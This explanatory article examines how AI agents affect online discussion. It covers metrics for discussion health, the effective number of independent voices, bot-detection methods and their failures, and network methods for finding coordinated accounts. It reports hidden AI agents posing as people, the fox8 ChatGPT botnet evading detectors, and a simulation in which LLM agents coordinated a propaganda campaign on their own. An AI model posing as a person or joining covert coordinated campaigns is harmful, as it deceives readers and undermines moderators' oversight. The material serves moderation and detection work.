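# How AI agents change shared online discussion, and how to keep it healthy

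## What a shared discussion does, and who the agents in it are

A shared online discussion is a written conversation that many people can read and add to, such as a forum, the comments under an article, a question-and-answer site or a social network. AI agents now take part too. An agent is an account for which an AI model chooses and writes the posts, with little or no human review of each one. Some agents are labeled as AI, and some pose as people. On one network, Moltbook, agents write everything. Whoever runs a discussion has to decide which agents to admit and how much they may post, and notice when the discussion gets worse. To do this, they need some idea of what people were getting from the discussion in the first place.

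### What people get, and why it is easy to spoil

People mostly join shared online discussions to get answers. They also get their mistakes corrected and, as a by-product, pick up a sense of what others think. *Managing the Virtual Commons* (Kollock and Smith, 1994) describes all this on Usenet, a network of some 4,500 discussion groups that about two million people used in the early 1990s. Members asked for information, others replied, and members then argued over whether the replies were right. A reader who sees thirty comments for a proposal and two against it concludes that most people favour it, which is reasonable as long as the thirty comments come from thirty different people.

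An epistemic commons is a body of discussion and knowledge that many people draw on and contribute to. The term is an analogy with shared pasture, where, in the classic story, each herder gains the whole benefit of one more cow while the damage to the grass falls on everyone. Kollock and Smith argued that the scarce resource on Usenet was "bandwidth", by which they meant both the machines' capacity and members' capacity to pay attention. Any one member could reason, with some justification, that one more long or off-topic post made no difference. Machine capacity has since become cheap, but members' attention is still scarce.

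For most of the internet's history the labour of writing held this in check, since a long post took at least as long to write as to read. Agents remove that labour. Sarah Gilbert moderates AskHistorians, a Reddit community that accepts only in-depth answers. *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) explains that Reddit's voting system favours early posts, so a generated answer can collect votes while someone is still writing a good one. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) likens the mass of low-effort submissions to a denial-of-service attack on the people who check contributions. Open-source projects get spurious code changes, Wikipedia has prohibited nearly all AI-assisted contributions, and the preprint server arXiv has capped submissions. The same paper grants that AI also produces contributions of real value, but someone has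 to read every submission to find them.

A commons can also fail because people stop contributing. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) assesses an economic model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which people who work something out gain private knowledge and also add a little to public knowledge. If AI supplies the private knowledge, the public contributions dwindle. The paper cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on the programmers' site Stack Overflow, but treats the evidence for the wider model as partial. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) also reports fewer visits, fewer posts and less varied answers as people take their questions to chatbots. All of this can happen without any agents on the site, so a moderator can't conclude from falling numbers that agents drove people out.

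### Who is posting

The oldest automated participants are scripted bots, which follow fixed rules, so anyone who reads a bot's rules knows what it will do. One might post a summary whenever someone links to an encyclopedia. *Human-Machine Social Systems* (Tsvetkova and Yasseri) describes several on Reddit, including a "haiku robot" that nobody mistakes for a person and Automod, which applies moderators' rules to incoming posts. Automod does not reliably save moderators work, because they must keep updating its rules and answering people it has wrongly banned.

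An agent can't be read this way, because its posts depend on how the model interprets the thread. This also makes agents harder to spot. Detectors caught the older "copy-paste" bots because they resembled one another, but Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that agents can vary their slang, wording and posting times.

A person who writes with AI help is a different case. Someone who drafts a reply in Polish, has a model translate it and reads the result before posting is still the author for a forum's purposes. This person differs from an agent because a human reviews each post; the amount of machine-written text is a poor guide. AskHistorians allows some AI use, and Gilbert reports that false positives, meaning people wrongly taken for agents or bots, are often real experts, in one case a famous historian. People still learning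 English come under suspicion more than most. Some of the accused leave, so false positives do damage of their own.

Platforms also run their own assistants. Reddit's Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post breaks the "intent" of a community's rules, whereas Automod mostly looks for particular words and patterns. *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026) reports that Reddit tested Rules Hub in more than 700 communities and that moderators choose whether it flags posts or removes them. Such an assistant may shape a discussion more than any agent taking part in it, even if it never writes a comment.

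A hidden agent is an agent presented as a person. In the best-known case on Reddit, described by Global Dating Insights, a 2025 University of Zurich study used undisclosed AI profiles to test their influence on controversial topics, and users were angry when they learned of it afterwards. One operator may also run many hidden agents that back each other up. This is a form of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts work together while misleading others about their identities or connections.

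Reddit uses the same label for permitted automated accounts whether they follow a script or improvise. These accounts have shown an "[App]" label on their profiles since March 31, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Social Media Today reported that Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told users the label means a machine and not a person.

An agent is mechanically simple. Most platforms offer a programming interface, which lets software request data and submit posts without going through the web page. The agent's program requests a thread and receives each comment's text, author, time and identifying number. It combines these with the operator's standing instructions, such as a persona or a goal, into a prompt, the text that the model works from. The model returns a reply and the number of the comment to attach it to. The program submits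 both with the account's access key, and the platform publishes the reply as it would anyone's. After a pause, the program starts again. Nobody has to look at a reply before it appears, and each later reply takes the operator no more effort than the first. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) ran the reading and writing part of this loop on copies of Reddit threads. In each round, one agent read the whole thread, picked the post or a comment to answer, and wrote one comment, which the next agent read along with the rest.

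### Telling whether a discussion is healthy

No single number measures the health of a discussion. Each of the seven measures below can be counted, at least on a sample, but any one of them can improve while the discussion as a whole gets worse.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Posts answered | Share of posts that get a reply within, say, two days | Agents answer everyone while people stop answering |
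| Reciprocity | How far people who receive replies also reply to those who wrote them | A long quarrel between two people scores well |
| Range of ideas | Average similarity between comments in a thread (lower is broader) | Off-topic posts lower the similarity too |
| Independence of opinions | Effective number of voices, explained below | Independent guesses can all be bad |
| Accuracy | Share of sampled answers that a knowledgeable checker passes | It rises if people stop asking hard questions |
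| Civility | Share of posts free of abuse, by moderators' judgment or a toxicity classifier | It rises when dissenters leave |
| Whether people stay | Share of one month's posters who post again three months later | Regulars stay while newcomers give up |

Chakraborty and colleagues found some of these measures moving in opposite directions when they let agents continue 120 Reddit threads and compared the results with what people had written there. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the human threads averaged 0.108 and those of agents without personas 0.028, so a moderator who looked only at civility would have considered the agents an improvement. But the agents kept making much the same points. To measure this, software turned each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how closely the lists aligned. Average similarity was 0.225 among people's comments and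 0.541 among the agents', and giving the agents varied personas reduced it only to 0.458.

They also ran a live experiment with 221 students in nine threads. Without agents, 63% of participants received no reply. With agents, the figure fell to 27% or 21%, depending on whether the agents had personas. Some of that fall may be agents replying, since an agent got a turn after every two human comments. But the students' own comments also became more varied, with average similarity dropping from 0.40 to about 0.30, even though agents left to themselves had been repetitive. Every measure is worth computing twice, once for people alone and once for everybody.

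Most dashboards put volume of activity first, but it doesn't measure any of this. Suppose a forum has 2,000 people who post once a day and 40 agents that post 50 times a day. The agents are 2% of the accounts and write half of the 4,000 daily posts. If they arrived last month, daily posts have doubled even though no more people have joined, and the number of accounts has risen by only 2%. Platforms have some reason to prefer the higher activity figures because, as Schroeder and colleagues note, fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Good moderation often reduces volume. AskHistorians, for example, deletes jokes, bare links and short answers to make room for long ones.

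### The effective number of voices

Crowds can judge well because individual mistakes cancel out. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) gives the usual conditions for a majority vote to work well: members must do better than chance, and their errors must not be highly correlated. Agents that share a model or an operator may not meet the second condition, and a standard formula from survey statistics shows how large the effect is.

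Suppose *n* accounts each estimate the same quantity, and each estimate has a random error with variance σ². If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has variance σ²/*n*, so it sharpens steadily as more accounts join. If instead every pair of estimates has correlation *r*, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The effective number of voices is the number of independent estimates that would give an equally precise average:

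$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

With *r* = 0 everyone counts in full, and with *r* = 1 the whole crowd counts as one voice. A thousand people whose opinions correlate at only 0.01 count as 1,000/10.99, or about 91 independent voices. Fifty agents with *r* = 0.5 count as 50/25.5, or about two. Adding more agents would not raise the total above two, because the formula has a ceiling of 1/*r*. Clemen and Winkler (1985) remarked in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that such ceilings tend to be low.

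When a question has a right answer, the correlation that matters is between errors. If a hundred people correctly report that a bridge is closed, their agreement is no cause for concern.

An error correlation of 0.5 seems reasonable for agents that run on one model, though the nearest measurements come from panels of language models that classify text, which is a different task from arguing in a forum. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers label 1,000 pairs of sentences and found an average error correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Mixing developers helped little. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 model configurations to check product labels, measured a correlation of 0.53 within a model family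 and 0.34 across families. The ten models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) did somewhat better and were worth 3.51 judges. The estimate also depends on the measure used. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) put 32 models at about two votes by right-or-wrong errors, but at between 2.3 and 3.8 by how closely they matched the spread of human answers. Among forum agents, varied personas might lower the correlation, while a shared script would push it towards 1.

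The correlation of 0.01 for people is the weaker assumption. Kohli also estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kinds of task, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 under the formula. With that much correlation, 1,000 people would count as only 6 to 12 independent voices. The items in those tasks were chosen partly because they were ambiguous, and forum members who read each other's posts before writing their own could be even more correlated.

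The formula also describes averages, but readers sometimes only check which side has more posts, which amounts to taking a majority vote. According to *The Phases of Hierarchy* (McCaul, 2026), adding independent inputs makes an average more precise without shifting its expected value, but in a majority vote it makes a small bias more decisive.

In the invented forum, with the original correlations, the 2,000 people are equivalent to about 95 independent voices and the 40 agents to about two. The agents' fifty posts a day don't change that if each agent keeps repeating one opinion. But a reader who weights every post equally gives the agents half the total weight. If the agents' errors are unrelated to the people's, the variance of the overall average is then ¼ × σ²/95 + ¼ × σ²/1.95, or about 0.13σ², the same as for about eight independent voices. Counting each account once, however much it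 posts, brings the figure back up to about 97. With a human correlation of 0.08, weighting every post equally causes a smaller loss, from about 12 voices to 7, because the people's errors were less independent to begin with.

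## Estimating how much of a discussion is automated

The invented forum had 40 agents, but a moderator of a real forum has to estimate the number. The moderator can score accounts by their behavior, score texts by how they read, or have people examine a random sample. These methods measure different things, so two careful estimates for the same site can disagree.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
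|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring accounts | Profile, posting times, contacts, recent posts | A score for each account, and the share above a cut-off | Agents unlike the examples it learned from |
| Scoring text | Passages of about 50 words or more | The share of posts that look machine-written | Short replies, and whether a person chose to post the text |
| Auditing a sample | A few hundred accounts or posts, with everything the site knows about them | A share with a margin of error | Agents that fool the auditors, and rare agents if the sample is small |

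### Scoring accounts by behaviour

Most research on this question has been about Twitter, and much of it relied on one classifier, first called BotOrNot and later Botometer. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) describes how it worked. Software collected up to 200 of an account's recent tweets and 100 tweets that mentioned it, then reduced them to 1,150 numbers, such as the count of digits in the screen name, the time between tweets and the proportion of verbs. A random forest of 100 decision trees, each voting "bot" or "human", turned these numbers into a score from 0 to 1. The training data consisted of 16,000 human accounts and about 15,000 bots that earlier researchers had caught with decoy accounts.

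Varol and colleagues scored about 14 million English-language accounts that had tweeted at least once a day on average over three months. They counted accounts as bots using the cut-off score that correctly classified the most accounts of known type. Training the classifier on the bots caught by decoys gave an estimate of 9%. Training it on a newer set, which they had labelled by hand and which included subtler bots, gave up to 15%. The well-known range of 9% to 15% therefore reflects the choice of training examples and isn't a margin of error. Twitter's own estimate in 2014 was 5% to 8.5%.

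The hand labels were not very reliable. Pairs of annotators agreed on 75% of accounts, but their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.41. That implies that random labelling in the same proportions would have produced agreement on about 58%. The original classifier agreed with the labels on 86% of accounts, after weighting to match the whole population. The remaining 14% is about as many accounts as the bots it was supposed to count. Errors in opposite directions may cancel in the total, but there is no guarantee that they do.

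### The dispute over Botometer

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on 4,134 accounts. Nearly half were easy cases: members of the US Congress, members of the German parliament and self-declared bots. The rest came from the set that Varol and colleagues had labelled by hand. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, then flagged those scoring above 0.76, a cut-off used in a published election study. Of the flagged accounts, 41% belonged to people, and about 80% of the bots were not flagged. These figures imply that Botometer flagged only about 5% of all accounts, a third of the true share of bots. It flagged only about 2.5% of the people, but they made up a large share of the flagged accounts because the sample contained far more people than bots. When the human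 accounts were all German politicians, 76% of the flagged accounts were human. During three months of daily checks, 27% of the self-declared bots scored above the cut-off on some days and below it on others.

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, examined accounts that such studies had counted as bots. The election study, by Keller and Klinger, had found that 9.9% of the followers of German parties were bots. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated it in 2019 with the same cut-off, they got 51.8%. Changes in the tool may explain part of the jump, since Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022), in *Botometer 101*, warn that results from different versions are usually not comparable. Gallwitz and Kreil examined every 2,500th of the 270,572 flagged accounts, 109 in all, and judged none of them to be a bot. More than a fifth of the 109 had tweeted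 only once. They also examined 121 flagged accounts from a study of vaccine tweets and found no sign of automation in 116, many of which belonged to doctors and researchers. The other five were harmless, such as an account that retweeted anything tagged #GreenEnergy.

Their best guess for the number of malicious bots among the parties' followers was zero, but the sample was too small to rule out a few. When none of *n* randomly chosen items has some property, the true share could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 109 accounts that is 2.8%, so up to about 7,400 of the 270,572 accounts that Botometer flagged could be malicious bots. The 521,991 followers could also include bots that Botometer failed to flag.

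Gallwitz and Kreil also had a theoretical objection. To make as few errors as possible, a classifier should call an account a bot when

$$p \cdot P(x \mid \text{bot}) > (1-p) \cdot P(x \mid \text{human})$$

where *x* stands for the account's features and *p* for the share of bots in the population. But *p* is the number that the researcher wants to find. Lowering the cut-off amounts to assuming more bots, so a researcher can get almost any answer by moving it. Botometer's developers had built an assumption of this kind into one of its scores. As Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023), in *Social Bots*, explain, it converts the raw score into a probability by Bayes' rule, taking *p* to be 15%, from the 2017 estimate.

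*Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a reply by six researchers, including two of Botometer's developers, Yang and Menczer. They count any partly automated account as a bot, whereas Gallwitz and Kreil had counted accounts that automatically post news headlines or copy posts from other apps as human. Judging a detector by a narrower definition than its own inflates its false positives. They also objected to tests on public figures, whose staff often run their accounts, and to condemning a whole field over one tool. They pointed out that platforms had removed malicious accounts that researchers found. But they agreed that bot detection is far from solved, and they recommended checking a subset of every result by hand.

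The argument about definitions explains only a small part of the failures. It could cover the five automated accounts in the vaccine sample and at least eight in the German one, whose owners had cross-posted or let a game tweet for them, but most of the rest showed no automation. The complaint about testing on public figures also doesn't fit these samples, since few of the accounts belonged to them. It fits Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test better, though when they examined the 27 politicians Botometer had flagged, they found anything resembling automation in only one, who had linked her Facebook account. Cresci and colleagues have a stronger case that the conclusion is too broad, because we can infer little from Botometer's failure about methods that look for groups of accounts acting together.

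Yang and colleagues suggest comparing the whole distribution of scores between groups instead of using a cut-off. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise against this because groups with the same share of bots produced differently shaped distributions.

Twitter ended free data access for researchers in 2023, the year it became X, and the original Botometer stopped working as a live service. Its successor returns scores from data collected before June 2023, according to OSoMe's *Botometer X Python API*. Users can also get new scores by supplying their own data, according to Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*. Cresci and colleagues write that outside researchers can also apply for data under the European Union's Digital Services Act, though the reviews are opaque, or study open but smaller networks such as Mastodon and Bluesky.

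A moderator with access to a site's own logs is better placed to estimate automation than those researchers were, but still can't rely on existing classifiers, because AI-powered accounts evade them. Yang and colleagues prefer to label a batch of accounts from the discussion being measured and train a new classifier on those.

### Scoring text

A text classifier needs only the words, so outsiders can apply it to any public site. The most detailed recent figures come from Pangram, a company that sells one. Users of its browser extension agreed to share results from their ordinary browsing, which PPC Land puts at 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words. The shares that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated between April and June 2026, as The Decoder reports them, were:

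| Site | Posts of 50 to 250 words | Posts over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |

Most discussion on Reddit takes place in replies, and Pangram classed 98% of them as human-written. The academic study *Measuring the Footprint of Machine-Generated Text on Reddit* (La Cava, 2025) covered an earlier period, examining 51 communities from 2022 to 2024. Using a deliberately conservative method, it also found machine-written text to be marginal overall, with peaks of up to 9%.

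Headline figures often leave out these details. Gilbert puts LinkedIn at up to 40%, which matches Pangram's result for long posts only, and Reddit and Wikipedia at around 5%. The Wikipedia figure is two years old and comes from an October 2024 issue of the Signpost, Wikipedia's own newspaper. Gilbert's estimate that 16% of the internet is AI-generated comes from a dashboard run by GPTZero, another detection company. beSpacific's *The internet is filling up with AI* cited a figure of 18.4% for Substack from the same dashboard, well above either of Pangram's figures.

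In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, said the company's figures are probably a lower bound because people who install a detector tend to mute accounts that post AI-generated text. That's plausible, but the accounts they follow may also be unusual in other ways. Spero put the detector's false-positive rate at about one in 10,000.

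Text from before ChatGPT can be used to check a detector's false-positive rate. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) looked for AI authorship on web pages in the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* Fortune (2026) reports that 10% of a sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026 showed significant signs of it, compared with about 2% five years earlier. ChatGPT did not exist then, so much of that 2% is probably error. Pew also compared two versions of Pangram's detector. Their totals were reasonably close, but they differed most on the oldest pages, where Pangram 3.3 found very little AI authorship. A forum with an archive can run its classifier on posts from 2021, and the share flagged is roughly the false-positive rate for that community's way of writing.

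On the invented forum, people write 2,000 posts a day. If all were long enough to score, a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly flag about one human post every five days, while a rate of 2% would wrongly flag 40 a day.

These figures estimate how much text is machine-written, not how much of it agents posted. LinkedIn offered its members an AI writing tool for years, and posts written with it may be included in the 41% even though a person decided to post them. An agent's 20-word replies, however, would be left out because they fall below the 50-word minimum. The share of machine-written text could therefore be higher or lower than the share of posts by agents, and on a site like LinkedIn it is probably much higher. Reddit's policy explicitly separates the two questions. According to PPC Land (2026), Huffman said the company was focusing on whether a person is behind an account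 and leaving AI-written text to each community's own rules.

### Correcting a raw count

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 5% of people. On the invented forum, it flags 36 of the 40 agents and 100 of the 2,000 people. Only 26% of the 136 flagged accounts are agents, because the forum has fifty times as many people as agents. This is the base-rate problem, and it explains how Botometer could classify most people correctly and still produce such poor lists.

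The raw count would put the agents at 6.7% of accounts, when the true figure is 2%. But a moderator who knows the error rates can work backwards. Let *N* be the number of accounts, *A* the unknown number of agents, *s* the share of agents that the classifier catches and *f* the share of people that it wrongly flags. The number flagged is then *F* = *sA* + *f*(*N* − *A*), and solving for *A* gives

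$$A = \frac{F - fN}{s - f}$$

Here that is (136 − 0.05 × 2,040)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 34/0.85 = 40. This answers much of Gallwitz and Kreil's theoretical objection. Changing the cut-off changes how many accounts the classifier flags, but it also changes *s* and *f*, so the formula accounts for it without a prior guess about the share of agents.

The error rates must be right for this forum. When agents are rare, a small error in *f* affects the estimate more than anything else. If the classifier flagged 6% of people, the same 136 flags would mean 16 agents, and at 4% they would mean 63. At 7%, the formula returns a negative number.

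Published error rates can't simply be plugged into the formula, either. Varol and colleagues reported a false-positive rate of 15% and a false-negative rate of 11%. If 15% of Twitter accounts were flagged, putting those rates into the formula would give an estimate of zero bots. But they had measured the rates on accounts drawn equally from every part of the score range, which included far more borderline cases than Twitter as a whole, where most accounts scored low.

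### Auditing a sample by hand

A hand audit can supply the missing error rates or replace the classifier. Auditors draw accounts at random, read their histories and decide which are agents. On the invented forum, a sample of 200 accounts would contain about four agents, and finding four is consistent with agents making up anywhere from about 0.5% to 5% of accounts. Auditors can also draw 200 posts at random and investigate their authors to estimate the agents' share of posts, which is usually more useful for judging what readers encounter. About 100 of the posts would come from agents, giving a much clearer result of 50%, give or take seven percentage points.

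Combining the methods saves work. Suppose the auditors examine all 136 flagged accounts and correctly identify 36 agents. They then examine 200 of the 1,904 unflagged accounts and probably find no agents, since there are only four in the whole group. If they find none, then by the 3/*n* rule up to 1.5% of the unflagged accounts, or about 29, could still be agents. The auditors can therefore estimate that the forum has between 36 and about 65 agents without using published error rates.

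This assumes that auditors can recognise an agent. Varol and colleagues' annotators had examples but no precise instructions, and spent an average of 33 seconds on a human account and 37 on a bot. That is probably too little time to judge an account that writes fluent, varied replies. Cresci and colleagues recommend using several independent annotators and publishing the criteria. Auditors should also judge accounts regardless of the opinions they express, because, as Gallwitz and Kreil note, people tend to mistake political opponents for bots. A larger sample won't reveal agents that fool every auditor, so the true share of agents may be higher than the audit's estimate.

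### Why removals don't measure prevalence

Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day. PPC Land reported the figure in March 2026 and later clarified that it was a long-standing average, not an increase, and that Reddit often removes the accounts before anyone sees their posts.

Estimating prevalence from removals requires knowing how long the accounts last. If arrivals and removals are in balance, the number present at any moment equals the number arriving each day multiplied by the average number of days they survive. The 100,000 accounts Reddit reports removing each day could therefore mean that about 70 are on the site at any time, if it catches them within a minute, or three million, if they survive for 30 days.

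The count of removals also leaves out every account that Reddit fails to catch, as Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) points out. The University of Zurich's accounts, for example, went unnoticed for months. A rise in removals could mean more bots, better detection, or the same operator registering again after each ban. If detection got worse, removals would fall while the number of bots grew.

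### What a false accusation does

The 100 people wrongly flagged on the invented forum are 5% of its human members. If the classifier ran every month and made its mistakes at random, it would wrongly flag 46% of human members at least once within a year. In practice, classifiers tend to make mistakes about the same people repeatedly. Varol and colleagues' classifier gave high bot scores to people who tweeted in several languages and to some who were just very active. Gilbert reports a similar pattern at AskHistorians, where members often accuse English learners and people with disabilities.

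Gilbert's team deletes public accusations, but it has banned real people by mistake. They can appeal, but Gilbert gives no figure for how many of those wrongly flagged leave anyway. Reddit users also worry about false flags. One said she had lost an Instagram account to a false flag and couldn't recover it even after sending in videos of herself. Others worried that people would report accounts with minority opinions as bots to trigger checks on them, according to PPC Land.

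Much of this harm is avoidable, because a moderator can run the classifier, correct the total and publish that estimate of prevalence without contacting members or acting on individual flags. Acting against an account requires stronger evidence than a flag, since about three out of four flags on the invented forum are wrong.

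## Finding accounts that secretly act together

A classifier that scores accounts one at a time can miss an operator whose accounts each look ordinary. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of name changes. It is not unusual for one account to change its name, but when a group of accounts keeps swapping the same names, it is unlikely to be a coincidence. A moderator has to compare accounts with each other to find such groups, and then decide whether the people behind them are deceiving anyone.

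### What counts as coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" in 2018. On July 31, it announced that it was shutting down 32 pages and accounts for such behaviour, but did not name a group or country responsible (Facebook, 2018). That December, Gleicher (2018), its head of cybersecurity policy, released a video explaining how the term differed from "fake news".

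Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy defines inauthentic behaviour as deception by a network of accounts, pages or groups under the same control, meant to mislead Meta or its users or to evade its rules. Meta calls the behaviour "coordinated" when it is particularly sophisticated, relies on false identities, and involves active efforts to avoid detection or appear authentic. An earlier version of the policy also required that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate, but Meta has dropped that condition, so a network that only sells something can now qualify.

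A forum needs a lower threshold than Meta's, because three accounts one person uses to agree with himself are enough to mislead everyone else in the thread. But the behavior must still be both coordinated and inauthentic. This excludes union members who comment under their own names after an appeal from the union, because they are coordinated but authentic. It also excludes a lone hidden agent, which is inauthentic but has nobody to coordinate with.

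The test for secret coordination is how accounts behave, not what they post. Facebook removed accounts on this basis, according to Gleicher (2019) in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Russia*. Whether a story is true doesn't show whether the accounts spreading it are fake, since fake accounts can spread true stories and thousands of real people can sincerely repeat a false one. A moderator who judges behavior doesn't have to rule on who is right, and can apply the same test to both sides of an argument. But outsiders can't easily check the decision, because much of the evidence is private. ISD's *Hoodwinked 2* (2020) described Facebook's policy as "still somewhat cloaked in mystery" two years after the first removals.

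### Building a similarity network

Pacheco and colleagues start with a guess about what an operator might be doing, because the guess determines what to record. Someone promoting a website will leave shared links, and someone inflating a post will leave votes or reposts. The method then has four steps:

1. Record what each account shares and when, leaving out accounts with too little activity to compare.
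2. Give each shared item a weight that is lower the more accounts shared it, since it isn't suspicious if many people mention the same celebrity.
3. Calculate the similarity between every pair of accounts.
4. Keep only the links that are too strong to be chance, and read off the groups of accounts that remain connected.

For steps 2 and 3, Pacheco and colleagues often used a weighting called TF-IDF and a measure called cosine similarity. If account *a* shared item *j* a total of *c* times, and *n* of the *N* accounts on the site shared it at least once, then

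$$w_{aj} = c_{aj}\,\log_{10}\frac{N}{n_j}, \qquad \text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_j w_{aj}\,w_{bj}}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_{aj}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j w_{bj}^2}}$$

The similarity is 0 for two accounts with nothing in common and 1 for two that share the same things in the same proportions.

Suppose a forum has 1,000 accounts. Half of them, including accounts A, B, C and D, have shared the same news story once, so the story has a weight of log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3. The four have also shared some obscure links. Only ten accounts have posted each of these links, so each has a weight of log₁₀ 100, or 2.

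| Account | Obscure links shared | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | P, Q, R | – | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| B | P, Q, R, S | 0.87 | – | 0.87 |
| C | Q, R, S | 0.67 | 0.87 | – |
| D | T, U, V | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For A and B, the top of the fraction is 0.3² + 3 × 2² = 12.09 and the bottom is 3.48 × 4.01 = 13.95, so their similarity is 0.87. D shares only the news story with the others. Without the weights, D's similarity to A would have been 0.25.

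With a cut-off of 0.8, the links A–B and B–C remain, so A, B and C form a cluster and D stays outside. A and C share a cluster even though their similarity is below the cut-off, because both are similar to B. Long chains of such links can group people who have little to do with one another.

Timing can help here. Suppose A and B posted the same links within minutes of each other, and C found them on the forum and reposted them two days later. If the moderator records "link Q, Monday, 9 to 10 a.m." instead of just "link Q", C no longer has anything in common with A or B and drops out of the cluster. Some researchers use much shorter windows. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes a study that linked accounts if they retweeted the same tweet within 10 seconds of it appearing, and a toolkit that also looks for identical text and for replies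 to the same post.

The hardest choice is where to set the cut-off. Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 0.5% or 1% of links in three of their five cases. This is practical, but it always keeps some links, even if nobody is coordinating. The invented forum of 2,040 accounts has about 2.08 million pairs. If a tenth of them have some overlap, keeping the top 0.5% leaves about 1,040 links.

A better test, which Pacheco and colleagues proposed for later work, is to shuffle the records many times and see how often chance alone produces a similarity at least as high as the real one. The shuffle should preserve how much each account posted and how popular each item was. The test also has to allow for the number of comparisons. If the moderator accepts any link that chance would produce at most one time in a thousand, about 2,080 of the forum's pairs will pass by chance. The limit has to be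 about one in two million to reduce the expected number of false links to one.

Even with the rougher cut-offs, the method found groups that would otherwise have been hard to find. In one case, six Twitter accounts shared seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and appeared to be raising money from both sides. In another, 315 of 2,945 accounts posting images about the Hong Kong protests fell into three clusters, one supporting the protests and two opposing them. Pacheco and colleagues checked Botometer scores in three cases, and in two, most of the coordinated accounts scored as human. Some of those were probably people, but Botometer missed most bots in later tests, so a low score is weak evidence that an account is run by a person.

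### What language models have changed so far

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, described a Twitter network they called fox8, which mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They found it because its operator carelessly let software tweet the stock replies ChatGPT gives when it declines a request. They searched for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 9,112 accounts that had used it. In a sample of 100, about three quarters were probably people quoting ChatGPT, but several of the others kept linking to the same three websites. Yang and Menczer identified the 1,140 accounts that had linked to at least one of these sites as the fox8 network.

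Botometer scored nearly all of these accounts as human. GPTZero's text detector gave near-zero probabilities that the text was AI-generated, even for the refusals. OpenAI's text detector did better in a test on equal numbers of bots and people, but when Yang and Menczer tried it on 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, it flagged 815. They examined the 250 highest scorers by hand and found only a few suspicious ones.

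Comparing the accounts worked better. On average, each followed about 13 others in the network, and this number varied much less than among ordinary users. Any two of them were also about 12 times as likely to exchange replies as two accounts from a comparison group interested in AI. The links they shared are weaker evidence that the method works, because Yang and Menczer had used those links to select the accounts. The accounts had an average of 74 followers each, about 14 of which belonged to the network. Yang and Menczer don't report how many people read the tweets.

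The fox8 accounts followed set rules and used ChatGPT only to write. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when agents also decide what to do. The researchers built a simulated network resembling X with 50 agents, all running on the same model. Ten were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign. In the first version, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third, they also held regular strategy discussions. The researchers ran each version three times.

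Even when operators didn't know who their teammates were, 82% of their re-shares went to one another's posts. The figure was 96% when they knew their teammates and 94% when they also held discussions. Across these three versions, ordinary agents re-shared each operator post an average of 0.75, 1.02 and 1.19 times, while comments stayed at about one for every three posts. The University of Southern California announced the study in March 2026. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that a later run with 500 agents gave consistent results.

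The agents chose their own actions, but people gave them the goal, the hashtag and, in two versions, the list of teammates. The study's best-known finding is that knowing one's teammates is nearly as effective as planning together, but this may overstate the effect of the names alone. The main text says that operators received no coordination guidelines, while the appendix says that the prompt listing their teammates also contained "explicit instructions for coordination". Because the audience was made up of agents, the re-share figures also don't show how people would respond.

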